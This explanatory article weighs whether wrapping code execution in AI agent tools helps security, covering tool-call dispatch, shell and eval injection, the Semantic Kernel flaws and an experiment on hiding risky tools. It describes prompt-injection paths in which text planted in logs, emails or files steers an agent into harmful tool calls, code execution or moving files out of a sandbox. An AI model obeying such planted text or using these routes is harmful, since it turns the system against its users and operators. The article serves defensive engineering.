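# Does wrapping code execution in an agent tool make it safer or more dangerous?

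## What it means to put code execution behind a tool

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions in a loop and receives their results. The model itself only produces text, so a developer who wants the agent to search for hotels or write a report has to supply tools, which are functions that the agent program can run at the model's request. The program gives the model a tool definition for each one, containing its name, its description, and a schema that lists the names and types of its arguments. The tool itself is ordinary software, which sometimes works by running code. For instance, Microsoft's security researchers found that a hotel search built on Semantic Kernel, the company's framework for agents, ended in a call that evaluated Python code.

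The wrapper is the tool definition and the code between the model's request and the function that runs commands. Engineers disagree about how it affects security. Some regard it as a real control because it limits the model to what the tool offers. Others think it hides a dangerous function behind a harmless name. Still others think it matters little compared with the isolation around the running code.

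### Code-execution primitives

A code-execution primitive is a function that runs whatever code or command it receives. Python's `eval` is the standard example. It evaluates a string as a Python expression and returns the value, so the string `2 + 2` gives 4, and a string that calls a file-deletion function deletes the file. Ruf, Podoprigora and Zijlstra added a warning to Python's documentation: "This function executes arbitrary code."

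Programmers often use `eval` because it saves a few lines. MITRE's *CWE-95*, an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, includes a script that reads a list of numbers, parses it with `eval` and adds the numbers up. The script also runs any code that somebody types instead. The fix is to split the text at the commas and convert each piece to an integer, so none of the input is executed. MITRE lists this weakness as often prevalent in AI software and as common in dispatch code that calls many different functions. Such dispatch is much of what an agent program does.

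The other familiar primitive is a call that starts a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Python can start another program directly and pass it a list of arguments, so a semicolon in an argument is treated as ordinary text. If Python passes a shell a single string instead, certain characters, including the semicolon, separate commands or redirect output. According to Python's documentation, which aldwinaldwin (2019) quoted on the language's bug tracker, an application that invokes a shell is responsible for quoting those characters properly.

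### One tool call from start to finish

Take an agent that must count the lines matching some pattern in a company's log files, say to find out how many requests timed out overnight. The developer gives it a tool named `search_logs`. Here is a possible definition in the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which agents find and call tools that separate servers offer:

```json
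{
  "name": "search_logs",
  "description": "Count the lines that match a pattern in a folder of logs.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "pattern": { "type": "string" },
      "folder": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["pattern", "folder"]
  }
}
```

The agent program sends this definition to the model along with the user's question. The model receives the tool as text. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that the company's systems insert the definitions into the system message, the standing instructions that the model reads first. The model does not receive the code that implements the tool. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the company's model, Claude, receives only the schema and the results.

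If the model selects the tool, it still runs nothing. Varda and Pai, in *Code Mode*, an article on the blog of the network company Cloudflare, describe the mechanics. The model generates a special marker that opens a tool call, then a short message in JSON (a text notation for structured data), then a closing marker. The software around the model spots the markers, pauses generation and passes the message to the agent program. For the log question the message could be:

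```json
{ "name": "search_logs",
  "arguments": { "pattern": "timeout", "folder": "web" } }
```

The next step is dispatch, in which the agent program matches the request to a tool and runs it. Two checks usually happen around this point, one of which is that the tool exists. OpenAI's sample dispatch code compares the requested name with the known function names and raises an error if none match. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies an "Unknown tool" error for the same case.

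The other check is that the arguments fit the schema. OpenAI's strict mode ensures that the model generates arguments that fit, and an application can also check them when they arrive. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* suggests returning an error that names any missing required argument, after which Claude will usually try two or three times to correct the request.

Both checks concern form, so a schema that requires a string accepts any string. The MCP specification has an example tool called `execute_sql`, whose `query` argument is a string of SQL, the language of database queries. Its schema accepts a command that deletes a table as well as one that looks up data. Developers can write tighter schemas, as in OpenAI's weather example, which permits only two values for the temperature unit. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) advises developers to also check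 values against expected ranges and against the context in which the tool will use them. Determining whether a particular user may make a particular call with those values requires a separate check, per-call authorisation.

When the function finishes, the agent program puts the function's output (for example, the number 412) into a result message tied to the original request and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model then answers the user or requests another call, and the loop repeats until the model responds without a tool request. The developer decides whether a person watches any of this. The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but it doesn't require any particular way of involving one.

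MCP matters here because it separates the people who write wrappers from the people who write agents. An agent program asks an MCP server for its list of tools, shows the definitions to the model and sends the model's requests back to the server, which runs them. As Varda and Pai point out, this works even if the two groups have never heard of each other. Anthropic introduced the protocol in November 2024 and later donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, as Model Context Protocol announced. The NSA calls it the de facto standard, and Model Context Protocol (2026) put downloads of its main development kits at close to half a billion a month. The specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs, but the protocol cannot enforce this, so a developer who connects an agent to somebody else's server relies on checks that the server's author may not have written.

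### Prompt injection

Tool results go back into the same stream of text as everything else the model reads. According to Varda and Pai, the model processes them exactly as it processes user input, apart from the markers that show a tool produced them. Those markers do not stop a sentence in the result from working as an instruction. An attacker can exploit this by planting instructions in text the model will read, which is called prompt injection.

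Log files can easily carry such text. A web server typically records the address each visitor requests and the name their browser reports, and a visitor can put any words in either. An agent investigating an outage will probably read some of those lines as well as count them, so a stranger with no access to the agent can put sentences in front of its model. The NSA describes a later stage of the same problem, in which instructions hidden in one agent's output steer the next agent that reads it.

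The dispatch code receives the request as a tool name and two strings. Nothing in it records whether the user's question, the developer's instructions or a line in a log led the model to choose those strings. The agent program therefore can't use a folder name's origin to accept it from an honest request and refuse the same name from a hijacked one. Microsoft concludes that developers must treat any parameter the model can influence as attacker-controlled input. Most of these values will be innocent, but the code has to withstand the ones that aren't. Microsoft compares the situation to the early web, when applications passed visitors' input straight into database queries.

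An injected instruction can't change an argument that the model never fills in. OpenAI advises developers not to ask the model for values that the application already knows. For example, if a customer has already picked an order from a menu, the program should supply the order number, and the refund function should have no parameter for it. OpenAI gives this as advice on getting function calls right, but it also has this security benefit.

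### Four ways to build the log search

A developer could give the log-counting agent any of the following.

| Build | What the model fills in | What runs | What the running code can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Raw shell tool | A whole command | A shell | Whatever the agent program's account can reach |
| (b) `search_logs`, pasting its arguments into a command | A pattern and a folder | A shell | Whatever the agent program's account can reach |
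| (c) `search_logs`, calling a library function | A pattern | Text-matching code, no shell | One fixed folder, since the code opens no other |
| (d) Raw shell tool in a sandbox | A whole command | A shell | Only the files, processes and networks that the sandbox allows |

Anthropic's *Bash tool* is a real product feature that works like build (a). Claude specifies a command, and the application runs it in a shell session that stays open between calls. This is far more capability than counting lines requires, but it is very convenient because the model can also count timeouts per hour or compare two servers without anyone writing a new tool.

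Build (b) has the tidy definition shown earlier, and its implementation might be two lines of Python:

```python
def search_logs(pattern, folder):
    command = f"grep -rh '{pattern}' {folder} | wc -l"
    return subprocess.check_output(command, shell=True)
```

Here `grep` finds the matching lines and `wc` counts them. The flaw is that the function joins the developer's command and the model's strings into one string before the shell reads it, so the shell cannot distinguish the developer's text from the model's. OpenStack's *Python Pipes to Avoid Shells* gives a similar example, a function that pastes a website's address into a command to fetch the page and count its lines. It returns the right number for an ordinary address, but it also lets a malicious user chain further commands after the legitimate one. Build (b) can also fail without an attacker. If someone searches for "can't connect",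 the apostrophe ends the quotation in the command too early.

The developer can fix this and keep `grep` by starting the program directly and passing its arguments as a list, so that no shell interprets them. MITRE's *CWE-78*, the entry on operating-system command injection, recommends functions that work this way. It also warns about argument injection, in which the outside string acts as an option to the program the developer chose.

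Build (c) removes the shell and leaves no code-execution primitive. Its function opens the files in one folder, whose path the developer hard-coded, and tests each line with Python's text matching. Little changes for the model, because the tool definition loses only one argument and the model was never shown (b)'s implementation.

In build (d), the model can again write any command, but the shell runs inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks and processes running code can reach. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes such a tool for the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in which the operating system enforces the file and network limits. For the log search, the developer would let the shell read the log folder and give it no network access.

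None of the four is new with AI. MITRE's entry describes two forms of command injection. In the first, the programmer chooses which program runs and lets outsiders supply an argument, as in (b). In the second, the application passes along a whole command, as in (a). The entry's suggested remedies include library calls and sandboxes. However, it doesn't fully fit the raw shell tool, because MITRE assumes the programmer never intended an untrusted party to supply the whole command, whereas a developer who installs a raw shell tool intends the model to supply it every time. Whether (a) counts as a flaw therefore depends on whether the model counts as a trusted party, and it is hard to treat a model that reads strangers' text as one.

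### Three comparisons

To say whether a tool makes code execution safer or more dangerous, we need a baseline to compare it with. People use at least three, and they lead to different questions about the same tool.

Suppose the team already runs build (a), which offers the model the raw primitive, and someone proposes replacing it with `search_logs`. The important question is which commands the model could request before but no longer can. For (c), a reviewer can answer this by reading the code. For (b), the answer depends on whether the model can use the two strings to inject other commands. It also depends on whether the team removes the raw shell tool, since an agent with both tools can still request everything it could before.

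The question changes if only the developer's own code called the primitive before. For example, the `grep` line might have been in a nightly script with the pattern and folder hardcoded. Turning that script into a tool doesn't change the primitive, but it lets the model call it and, through the model, anyone whose text the model reads. Microsoft fixed one of the Semantic Kernel flaws by doing the opposite, removing the model's access to a file-copying function while still letting developers' code call it.

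The remaining baseline is no code execution at all. MITRE's first suggestion for `eval` is to rewrite the program so that it does not need `eval`, and by that standard the team has to justify using code execution in the first place. Sometimes a shell lets the agent do much more than build (c) does. If the team next asks for timeouts per hour, excluding automatic health checks, a developer has to extend (c), while (a) and (d) need only a new sentence from the user. In other cases the shell adds nothing, and is there because pasting together a command was the quickest way to write the function.

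The sandbox complicates all three comparisons because it changes what running code can reach but not what the model can ask for. Someone who compares (b) on an ordinary server with (d) changes both at once and can't tell which one caused the difference. People who agree about the code can also disagree because they chose different baselines. A developer who replaced a raw shell with build (b) and a reviewer who remembers the nightly script are judging different changes, even though they are looking at the same two lines of Python.

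## The case that a wrapper makes code execution safer

The argument for wrapping starts from an agent that already has a raw shell, build (a). A developer takes the shell away and gives the model `search_logs` instead. People who favour this change make four claims for it:

- The narrow tool permits fewer actions than the shell did.
- Ordinary code can check its arguments as data.
- The developer gains one place for limits, logs and approval.
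- Text that an attacker plants can cause only what the remaining tools allow.

The claim about planted text matters most for an agent that reads text written by strangers, and it doesn't hold if a tool can do more than its schema indicates.

### Fewer possible actions

OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance for software developers, lists "excessive agency" among the top ten risks for applications built on language models. This weakness lets a model's unexpected or manipulated output cause damaging actions. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends avoiding open-ended tools where possible, such as one that runs a shell command or fetches any web address, and building tools with narrower functions instead.

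OWASP gives the example of an application that has to write output to a file. If the developer uses a tool that runs shell commands, the model can also run any other command. OWASP considers a tool that only writes files more secure. Google's guidance for app developers, Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, makes the same recommendation. It contrasts a tool that reads one type of user setting with a tool that executes any shell command.

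Replacing build (a) with build (c) limits the log agent to one kind of search, where before it could run any command. File writing needs more care than OWASP's short example suggests, because a tool that can write any file anywhere can put code where another program will later run it. The developer also has to restrict the tool to a fixed folder.

Excessive agency ranked sixth on OWASP's list in 2025. In OWASP's announcement of the new edition (OWASP, 2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says it is "now number three". The new ranking gives three-quarters of the weight to a vote of practitioners and the rest to 7,714 recorded incidents, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) by the security vendor Invicti. Bargury says the vote and the incidents agree most clearly on excessive agency.

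That is decent evidence that agents with too much power cause real harm, but weaker evidence for wrappers, since nobody compared agents that had a shell with agents that had narrow tools. OWASP's category also covers more than the choice of tool. The 2025 edition lists three root causes: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. A narrower tool reduces excessive functionality. If the tool connects to a database with an account that can delete records, or acts without anyone's approval, the developer has to fix that separately.

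### Arguments that ordinary code can check

Checking a shell command requires working out what it will do, and no program can do that for every command. A narrow tool's arguments are much simpler to check. If `search_logs` takes a date, the wrapper can confirm that it is a date. If it takes a folder, the wrapper can accept only `web`, `mail` or `billing` and look up the real path itself. The search pattern is harder to check because it has to remain free text, so its safety depends on what the function does with it.

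Database programmers faced this problem decades ago. Early websites built a query by pasting a visitor's text into a line of SQL, just as build (b) pastes the model's text into a shell command. The database received a single string and parsed all of it, including any SQL that the visitor had typed. The repair was the parameterised query, in which the developer writes the SQL in advance and leaves a placeholder for the value:

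```sql
SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE customer = ?
```

The database first parses this line as a query that finds the rows where the customer matches some value and returns the balance. The application supplies the value separately, after parsing, so the database only compares it with the names in the table and never parses it as a command. The apostrophe in a name like O'Brien no longer breaks the query. If somebody types SQL into the name field, the database searches for a customer whose name is that text.

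This worked because nobody had to recognise an attack. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* states that with such queries the database always distinguishes code from data, whatever the user types. It strongly discourages the older method of escaping because it is fragile and database-specific. In escaping, the application marks dangerous characters in the text before pasting it into the query.

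Placeholders can't stand for table or column names, though, because the database needs those names to parse the query. For these, OWASP advises having the code map each permitted input to a name the developer wrote and refuse everything else. A similar distinction applies to a tool's arguments. The pattern in `search_logs` can be any text as long as the function treats it purely as a value, but the folder should come from an allowlist.

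Some security specialists distrust the comparison with SQL. David C calls it dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and a prompt has no equivalent of SQL's placeholder, so he thinks developers may never fully fix prompt injection. He instead calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority.

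He is right about text going into the model. But the model's output goes into ordinary software, where the old fix still works. In build (c), for example, no shell parses the pattern, even if an attacker chose it. A good wrapper can therefore keep the model's text from being run as a command, though it can't stop the log line from misleading the model.

### One place for limits, logs and approval

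A wrapper gives the developer a place to put safety checks. If every log search goes through one function, the developer can set a time limit there, record each call with its arguments, and require a person's approval before an expensive search runs. OWASP recommends putting approval inside the tool that performs the action. In its example, an application that writes social media posts for a user asks for approval in the code that publishes the post. OWASP also recommends complete mediation, in which the systems behind the tools check every request against a security policy instead of leaving the decision to the model. However, a developer can easily authorise the tool once and never check the individual calls.

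A shell makes it harder to require approval for a particular kind of action, because many different commands can have the same effect. Someone who wants to approve every outgoing message has to recognise every command that could send one. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) considered adding confirmation to a file assistant that works through a shell. They expected users to face many commands that people without computing expertise couldn't understand, and they thought an attacker could probably disguise a harmful command as a harmless one.

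Logs are useful mainly after something has gone wrong. OWASP says that logging and rate limits can reduce damage but don't prevent excessive agency. Still, David C points out that attackers will probably need several attempts, so failed tool calls can reveal an attack early. A narrow tool should produce more of these failures than a shell, because a request for a folder that isn't on the list causes an error that somebody can investigate, while a shell would run the equivalent command.

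None of these limits and logs cover requests that go through a raw shell tool, if the agent still has one.

### A fixed menu and injected text

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection, suggests making the pessimistic assumption that once an attacker's text has reached the model, the attacker controls every tool call the model can make. Under that assumption, the attacker can do only what the tools allow.

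Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the action-selector pattern, which takes this idea furthest. The model reads the user's request and picks an action from a list the developer wrote in advance. The program runs that action and never returns the result to the model. They compare the model to a "switch" statement, which picks one of several branches in a program. Their example is a customer service chatbot that can only fetch a link to the customer's last order, direct the customer to the password settings, or direct them to the payment settings. An action can also have blanks for the model to fill in, as in a prewritten SQL query with placeholders.

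Suppose the log agent sent its results straight to the user. If a user asked how many web requests timed out, the model would select `search_logs` with the pattern `timeout`, and the program would display 412 on the user's screen. The model would never read the number or any line of the logs, so a sentence that a stranger planted there couldn't influence it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call a file assistant of this kind "trivially immune" to prompt injection.

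Much of that immunity comes from keeping tool results away from the model. An ordinary agent with the same short list of actions would read what its tools returned, and an attacker could use that text to steer it to any action on the list. The user's own request can still carry an attack, since people sometimes paste text from elsewhere without reading it closely. Such text could influence which action the model picks and how it fills in the parameters, but it couldn't add an action to the list, provided that the code treats the parameters as data.

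The agent loses a lot in exchange. Because it never learns the count, it can't notice that the count is unusually high and look at another server. It also can't correct a failed search or explain the result in a sentence.

A typical request to the file assistant is to find every tax-related PDF and move them into one folder. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that an agent with a shell could in principle do all such tasks, but any file it read might contain instructions. With fixed actions, the developer who designs them does most of the work, and the assistant mostly loses the ability to search loosely by meaning, which was the reason for using a model. The chatbot may refuse a reasonable request that its developers never anticipated.

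### An experiment on hiding tools

Most of the case so far rests on reasoning about designs, but Iyer and Babu (2026) tested one part of it in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*. They tested whether injection attacks fail when the agent program offers only the tools that the current step requires. Their set of tools changes as a task proceeds, while in most agents it stays the same. In both cases the protection comes from leaving out a dangerous function.

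They simulated an office assistant with 100 tools for calendars, email and documents, and gave each tool a low, medium or high risk level. Searching and reading were low risk, while sending, deleting, sharing and paying were mostly high risk. Each risky tool also required authorisation, a fact that a trusted step had to establish first. For instance, the money transfer tool required a confirmed payment.

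Risk-aware causal gating looks for a sequence of tools that leads to the user's goal, adding a penalty for each risky tool in the sequence. It then offers the agent only the next tools in that sequence, leaving out any risky tool that lacks authorisation. If no tools remain, it offers one that can obtain the authorisation. If no such tool exists, it stops and asks for outside help.

In 80 of the benchmark's 182 tasks, a risky tool looked useful, although the agent didn't need it or wasn't yet authorised to use it. Iyer and Babu attacked the agent during those 80 tasks by planting an instruction in an email or file that it read. They phrased each attack in three ways, which made 240 attacks on each method. In the main test, the agent was a simple program with no language model. It always obeyed the planted instruction if it could see the tool the attacker wanted, which is the worst case for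 any defence. The attack success rate below is the share of attacks in which the agent called the tool the attacker wanted.

| Tools the agent could see | Risky tools visible per step (average) | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26.00 | 100% | 100% |
| The ten that best matched the request by keyword | 2.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Those whose required inputs were available | 1.51 | 75% | 100% |
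| Only the next tools on the way to the goal | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
| The same, with the risk penalty and authorisation check | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |

The keyword method hid about nine-tenths of the risky tools but stopped none of the attacks, because the tool the attacker wanted was still on the menu each time. A short menu, including one trimmed by hand, protects against a particular misuse only if it omits the tool for that misuse.

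Iyer and Babu then repeated the attacks with seven language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon, comparing only the last two methods in the table. Every model called the attacker's tool in 25% of attacks without the authorisation check and in none with it. Every model also completed all the tasks that required a risky tool. The check raised the average amount of text the models processed per task by about 17%.

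The design nearly guarantees the zero, since an agent can't call a tool that the program refuses to run. The more informative result is that the agent could still finish its work with tools hidden, though this depended on the settings. With a smaller risk penalty, the method withheld tools that the agent needed and completed only 89% of tasks.

The 25% is less informative because it matches the 20 tasks out of 80 that Iyer and Babu built around a dangerous shortcut, as they acknowledge. They also forced the models to choose some tool wherever the service allowed this, so the identical scores probably don't show how often each model would obey a planted instruction when free to do nothing. They wrote all the tasks, risk levels and attacks themselves and haven't tested the method on anyone else's benchmark. None of the high-risk tools they list runs code. Their result supports taking a raw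 shell away from an agent that only needs to count lines, but it can't show that the `search_logs` tool that replaces it is safe.

### Misuse of the tools that remain

Hiding some tools does nothing about misuse of the others. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent misuse of a tool after authorisation, or harmful arguments to it. The problem can arise in one of their own benchmark tasks, where the agent has to read an email before answering it. Reading the email also counts as confirming the recipient, so the sending tool becomes available after the model has read whatever the email's author wrote.

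Parameterised queries leave the same gap. OWASP warns in its SQL guidance that an attacker can replace one legal value with another that the application is allowed to access but the attacker is not. If someone supplies another customer's name, the database will treat it purely as data and return that customer's balance.

The usual reply is that the possible loss is now limited. David C defines the potential impact of prompt injection as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. With build (a), an attacker could do anything the agent program's account permits, while with build (c) they could only count lines in one folder, which would do most companies little harm even if it happened every day. Invicti quotes the 2026 OWASP list as taking the same approach: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled."

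This is a good reply, but it works only if the implementation is as narrow as the schema suggests. One of OWASP's examples of excessive functionality is a tool that should run one particular shell command but fails to block others. Build (b) has this flaw, so its worst case is about as bad as a raw shell's. The agent program also has to block any tool that isn't on the current list, even if the model calls it by name. Iyer and Babu's guarantee depends on this enforcement, which they assume, and on the attacker being unable to forge an authorisation. When they allowed forgery, the attack success rate went back up to 25%.

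The developer also has to work out the worst case for all the tools together. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file assistant that commits in advance to using only two ordinary commands, for finding and moving files. Injected text could still make it search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. Similarly, `search_logs` is fairly harmless alone, but an agent that also has an email tool could send what it finds to a stranger.

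Finally, the company has to be able to afford the worst case. Suppose a shop's agent can issue refunds of up to $50, and the payment system allows it 20 refunds a day. An attacker who controls the agent completely can cost the shop at most $1,000 a day. Without those caps, the shop could lose everything in the payment account, even through a narrow tool like `issue_refund`. The caps have to be in code that the model can't change, preferably in the payment system itself, so that they still apply if the wrapper has a bug. OWASP similarly advises that an agent that recommends products should connect to the database through an account that can only read the product table.

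David C relays a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to what that person would have. Under this rule, an agent that reads strangers' log lines would keep only the tools that the company would give to strangers. Build (c) might pass if the counts aren't confidential. A raw shell on the company's server would fail, even though general code is useful for jobs that nobody planned.

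## The case that a wrapper makes code execution more dangerous

People who think wrapping adds danger usually compare the tool with software in which only developers' code can run commands, such as the nightly script that counted timeouts. They object that the tool creates a new way for text written by strangers to reach the shell. By that comparison, even an excellent wrapper can only keep the added risk small.

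Critics also worry that people will be less careful with a wrapped function. A developer who sees a tool named `search_hotels`, or a colleague who reviews the tool list before release, has little reason to expect it to evaluate code. If the wrapper contains a safety check, the team may trust the check without testing it and skip the sandbox they would have built around a raw shell. A commentator who writes as afadeev adds that developers can mistake the model's reformatting for validation. A city name in JSON that fits the schema looks more trustworthy than the message it came from, though nobody has checked anything except its form.

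Finally, many developers take the code that connects a model to its tools from a shared framework, so one mistake in the framework can end up in many products.

Two flaws in Semantic Kernel are a good test of these premises because Microsoft explained the faulty code and the repairs in May 2026. The flaws had been public since February, according to GCVE's *GHSA-2WW3-72RP-WPP4* (2026) and MITRE's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026).

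### A hotel search that evaluated Python

Microsoft's researchers built a hotel finder to demonstrate the hotel flaw, CVE-2026-26030. They gave the model a `search_hotels` tool with a `city` argument and kept the hotel records in Semantic Kernel's in-memory vector store. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model set `city` to `Paris`. The framework first filtered out hotels in other cities, then compared the rest with the request by meaning.

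The filter was a line of Python that the framework put together for each search:

```python
lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'
```

A lambda is a short function without a name. This one takes a record, `x`, and returns true if its city is Paris. The framework pasted the model's value between the quotation marks and passed the whole line to `eval`, which turned the text into a function.

Even an innocent value can break this. In a search for hotels in Val-d'Or, Quebec, the apostrophe would end the string early and cause a syntax error. An attacker could put valid Python after the apostrophe, and `eval` would run it as part of the program. Build (b) of the log search has the same fault, but with a shell instead of `eval`.

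Comparing two city names doesn't require `eval` at all. A developer who knew the field in advance could write:

```python
def in_city(record, city):
    return record.city == city
```

Here Python never parses the city as code, so Val-d'Or works and an attacker's text matches no hotel. A framework's authors can't know in advance which fields it will filter on, which may be why they chose a more general method. But Python can also look up a field by a name the developer has set, without evaluating any text.

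The framework's developers had foreseen that someone might smuggle code into a filter. They added a validator, which parsed the line into a syntax tree (a breakdown of the code into parts such as names, comparisons and function calls) before `eval` ran it. They relied on three protections:

- The validator accepted only a lambda expression, so it refused whole blocks of code such as class definitions.
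- It searched the tree for names on a blocklist, including `eval`, `exec` and `open`, and rejected any line that contained one.
- The framework then ran the filter without Python's built-in functions, in case something dangerous had got through.

Microsoft's researchers got past all of these defenses. The lambda rule restricted only the outer form of the line, and a lambda can contain almost any other expression. Removing the built-in functions took away some convenient names, but code could still get from a Python value to its type, and from there to much of the running program. The blocklist had to cover every such route to be safe, and it lacked several of the names involved. The validator also ignored one of Python's notations for accessing a named item, although the researchers didn't need to use it.

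Adding the missing names would have stopped this attack, but the developers still couldn't have known whether the blocklist was complete. A hotel filter needs only a field, a value, a comparison, and perhaps "and" or "or" to combine several comparisons, so it is much easier to list what is allowed and refuse the rest. Omissions from an allowlist are also easier to notice, because a legitimate search that needs a missing item fails and somebody reports a bug. A gap in a blocklist doesn't interrupt legitimate searches, so the first person to notice it may be an attacker.

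The repair, in version 1.39.4 of the Python package, has four parts.

| What the repair checks | Kind of list | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Types of expression | Allowlist | Permits constructs such as comparisons, Boolean logic, arithmetic and literal values |
| Function calls | Allowlist | Permits calls to safe functions only |
| Attributes of objects | Blocklist | Refuses attributes that lead into Python's hierarchy of types |
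| Bare names | Allowlist | Permits only the lambda's own parameter, such as `x` |

One part of the patch is still a blocklist. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) links to a code change that blocks dangerous attribute names, and the security vendor Miggo describes the patch the same way. On its own, that change would have repeated the original mistake with a longer list. With the allowlists also in place, a name missing from the blocklist matters less, because an attacker's expression would also have to use only permitted constructs and call only permitted functions.

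None of the four parts keeps the value separate from the code, as a parameterised query does. If the framework still pastes the city in unescaped, a hostile value might change which hotels the filter returns, even though it can't run a command. For example, Spring's *CVE-2026-40967* (2026) reports that several vector-store filters in Spring AI, a Java framework, didn't properly escape values, so outsiders could alter a query. The notice doesn't mention code execution.

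The hotel flaw supports the premise about a new path, since a stranger's text could reach `eval` through a city name. Microsoft (2026) filed it under "Exposed Dangerous Method or Function" in its security update guide, which places the fault in the connection between the model and `eval`. MITRE's record lists it as code injection, which places the fault in how the framework built the line. Both classifications are fair, because fixing either fault would have stopped the attack.

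These cases give less support to the premises about people. The developer of such a hotel finder never types `eval`, because the framework supplies it in the default filter, so a reviewer who reads only the developer's code won't see it. But Microsoft built the hotel finder as a demonstration, and no reviewer overlooked anything. Similarly, the validator didn't deserve trust, but nobody has shown that a team left out a sandbox because it trusted the validator.

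### A file-transfer helper that became a tool

The other flaw, CVE-2026-25592, involved a Semantic Kernel plugin that lets an agent run Python code in a cloud sandbox with its own file system. Code in the sandbox can't access the host, the machine that runs the agent program. Files still have to move between the two, so the plugin has helper functions that run on the host to upload and download them.

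In the .NET version of Semantic Kernel, a developer turns a function into a tool by placing the attribute `[KernelFunction]` above it. The framework then shows the model the function's name and argument schema. Microsoft found that someone had mistakenly put this attribute on a helper named `DownloadFileAsync`, which could save a file to any path on the host. An injected instruction could therefore lead the model to create a harmful file in the sandbox and save it where the host would later run it.

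The upload helpers in both the Python and .NET versions had the reverse problem. They accepted any path on the host, so the model could copy private files such as credentials into the sandbox.

The sandbox confined the running code as designed, but the model could call a function outside the sandbox that transferred the result out. Removing the mark was therefore enough to break the attack. The model could still create any file inside the sandbox, but the agent program no longer had a download tool that the model could call to move the file out. The fix did not require detecting malicious files or training the model to refuse suspicious requests.

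Microsoft also added a path check for developers whose own code calls the helper. The check converts the path to its full form, because steps up to a parent folder can obscure where it leads, and then compares it with a list of permitted folders. The check is useful even without the mark, since a developer's code might pass along a path that the model suggested. Microsoft added a similar protection for uploads, but developers have to switch it on.

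This case mostly fits the premise about a new path. The helper was reasonable while developers chose the file path, but it became dangerous once the model could choose it. The helper only wrote a file and wasn't a code-execution primitive, so a reviewer who searched the tools for `eval` or shell calls would have found nothing wrong with it.

This case counts against the premise about harmless names, because the name `DownloadFileAsync` describes what the function does. A reviewer could instead have overlooked the mark, which was a single line above code that looked fine. The case supports the premise about misplaced trust better than the hotel case did. Developers choose this plugin for its isolation, so they have good reason to let the model run code freely inside it. The isolation was real, but a tool placed next to it let the model bypass it.

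### How one flaw reaches many products

Microsoft compares frameworks such as Semantic Kernel, LangChain and CrewAI to an operating system for agents. They connect the model's output to the system's tools, so a single flaw in that connection carries what the company calls "systemic risk". The argument is sound, but the company doesn't say how many products either flaw affected. Semantic Kernel has more than 27,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, but stars measure interest, not use. The hotel flaw also applied only when a search tool used the in-memory store with its default filter. The advice in MITRE's record for anyone who couldn't upgrade was to avoid that store in production, and the flaw put less at risk for teams that had used it only for prototypes.

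Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, had already searched 11 frameworks for remote code execution (RCE) flaws, which let an outsider run code on somebody else's machine. Their program traced calls back from functions such as `exec` and `eval` to functions meant for app developers, and the team then checked by hand whether an attacker could exploit each chain of calls. They found 51 chains and 20 flaws, of which 19 allowed code execution, and the frameworks' developers confirmed 17. They also tested 51 apps and successfully attacked 17. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, later confirmed 365 flaws, most of which required several tools in sequence, in 19 of 20 agent apps, while *VIPER-MCP* (2026) extended the search to MCP servers. In June, Microsoft (2026) reported that a web page could start programs through AutoGen Studio,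 another tool for building agents.

Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of copying. They searched GitHub for six vulnerable functions from LangChain, LlamaIndex and PandasAI and found 453 code repositories. Many of these may have been experiments, so we can't tell from the number how many products were open to attack. The researchers also tested 24 apps for which they had source code and had confirmed the use of a vulnerable function. They attacked 14 of these successfully, which gives a rough measure of how often a framework's flaw survives into a finished app. They succeeded against only three of the other 27 apps, which they chose by their descriptions, but at least nine of those 27 couldn't run code at all.

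The same study has some evidence about names. One of the flaws was in a tool called `Calculator`, from the framework Griptape, which ran the model's code without checking it. The longest chain of calls passed through 12 functions, so a reviewer who started from the function's name would have had to follow a lot of code to reach the dangerous call. Most chains were much shorter, though, averaging two to six functions depending on the framework, so in many cases a reviewer who looked would have found the problem quickly.

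One fix to a shared framework can also protect many agents. Microsoft tells affected developers that they only need to upgrade, not rewrite their agents. Upgrading doesn't show whether someone had already exploited the flaw, so the company recommends investigating the whole period when a vulnerable version was running.

Frameworks can offer a common place for checks too. Semantic Kernel has function invocation filters, which Microsoft's developer blog describes as code that runs each time the agent program calls a function. *CVE-2026-25592 Detail*, the US government's NVD record of the file-transfer flaw, suggests using such a filter to check that the path in every call is on an allowlist. A developer could do this without waiting for the new version, but would first have to know that the helper was available to the model.

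### Bad wrappers, or a bad idea?

Someone who favours wrapping can accept almost all of this and blame the particular wrappers. The repaired framework still supports `search_hotels`, and the model still fills in the city, so the remedy for that flaw was a stricter wrapper. Nobody had meant to offer `DownloadFileAsync` as a tool, and withdrawing it follows OWASP's advice to leave out functions that the agent doesn't need. A team could even have kept the tool and restricted its path with the filter that NVD suggests. On this view, neither flaw is a reason to avoid a well-made `search_logs`.

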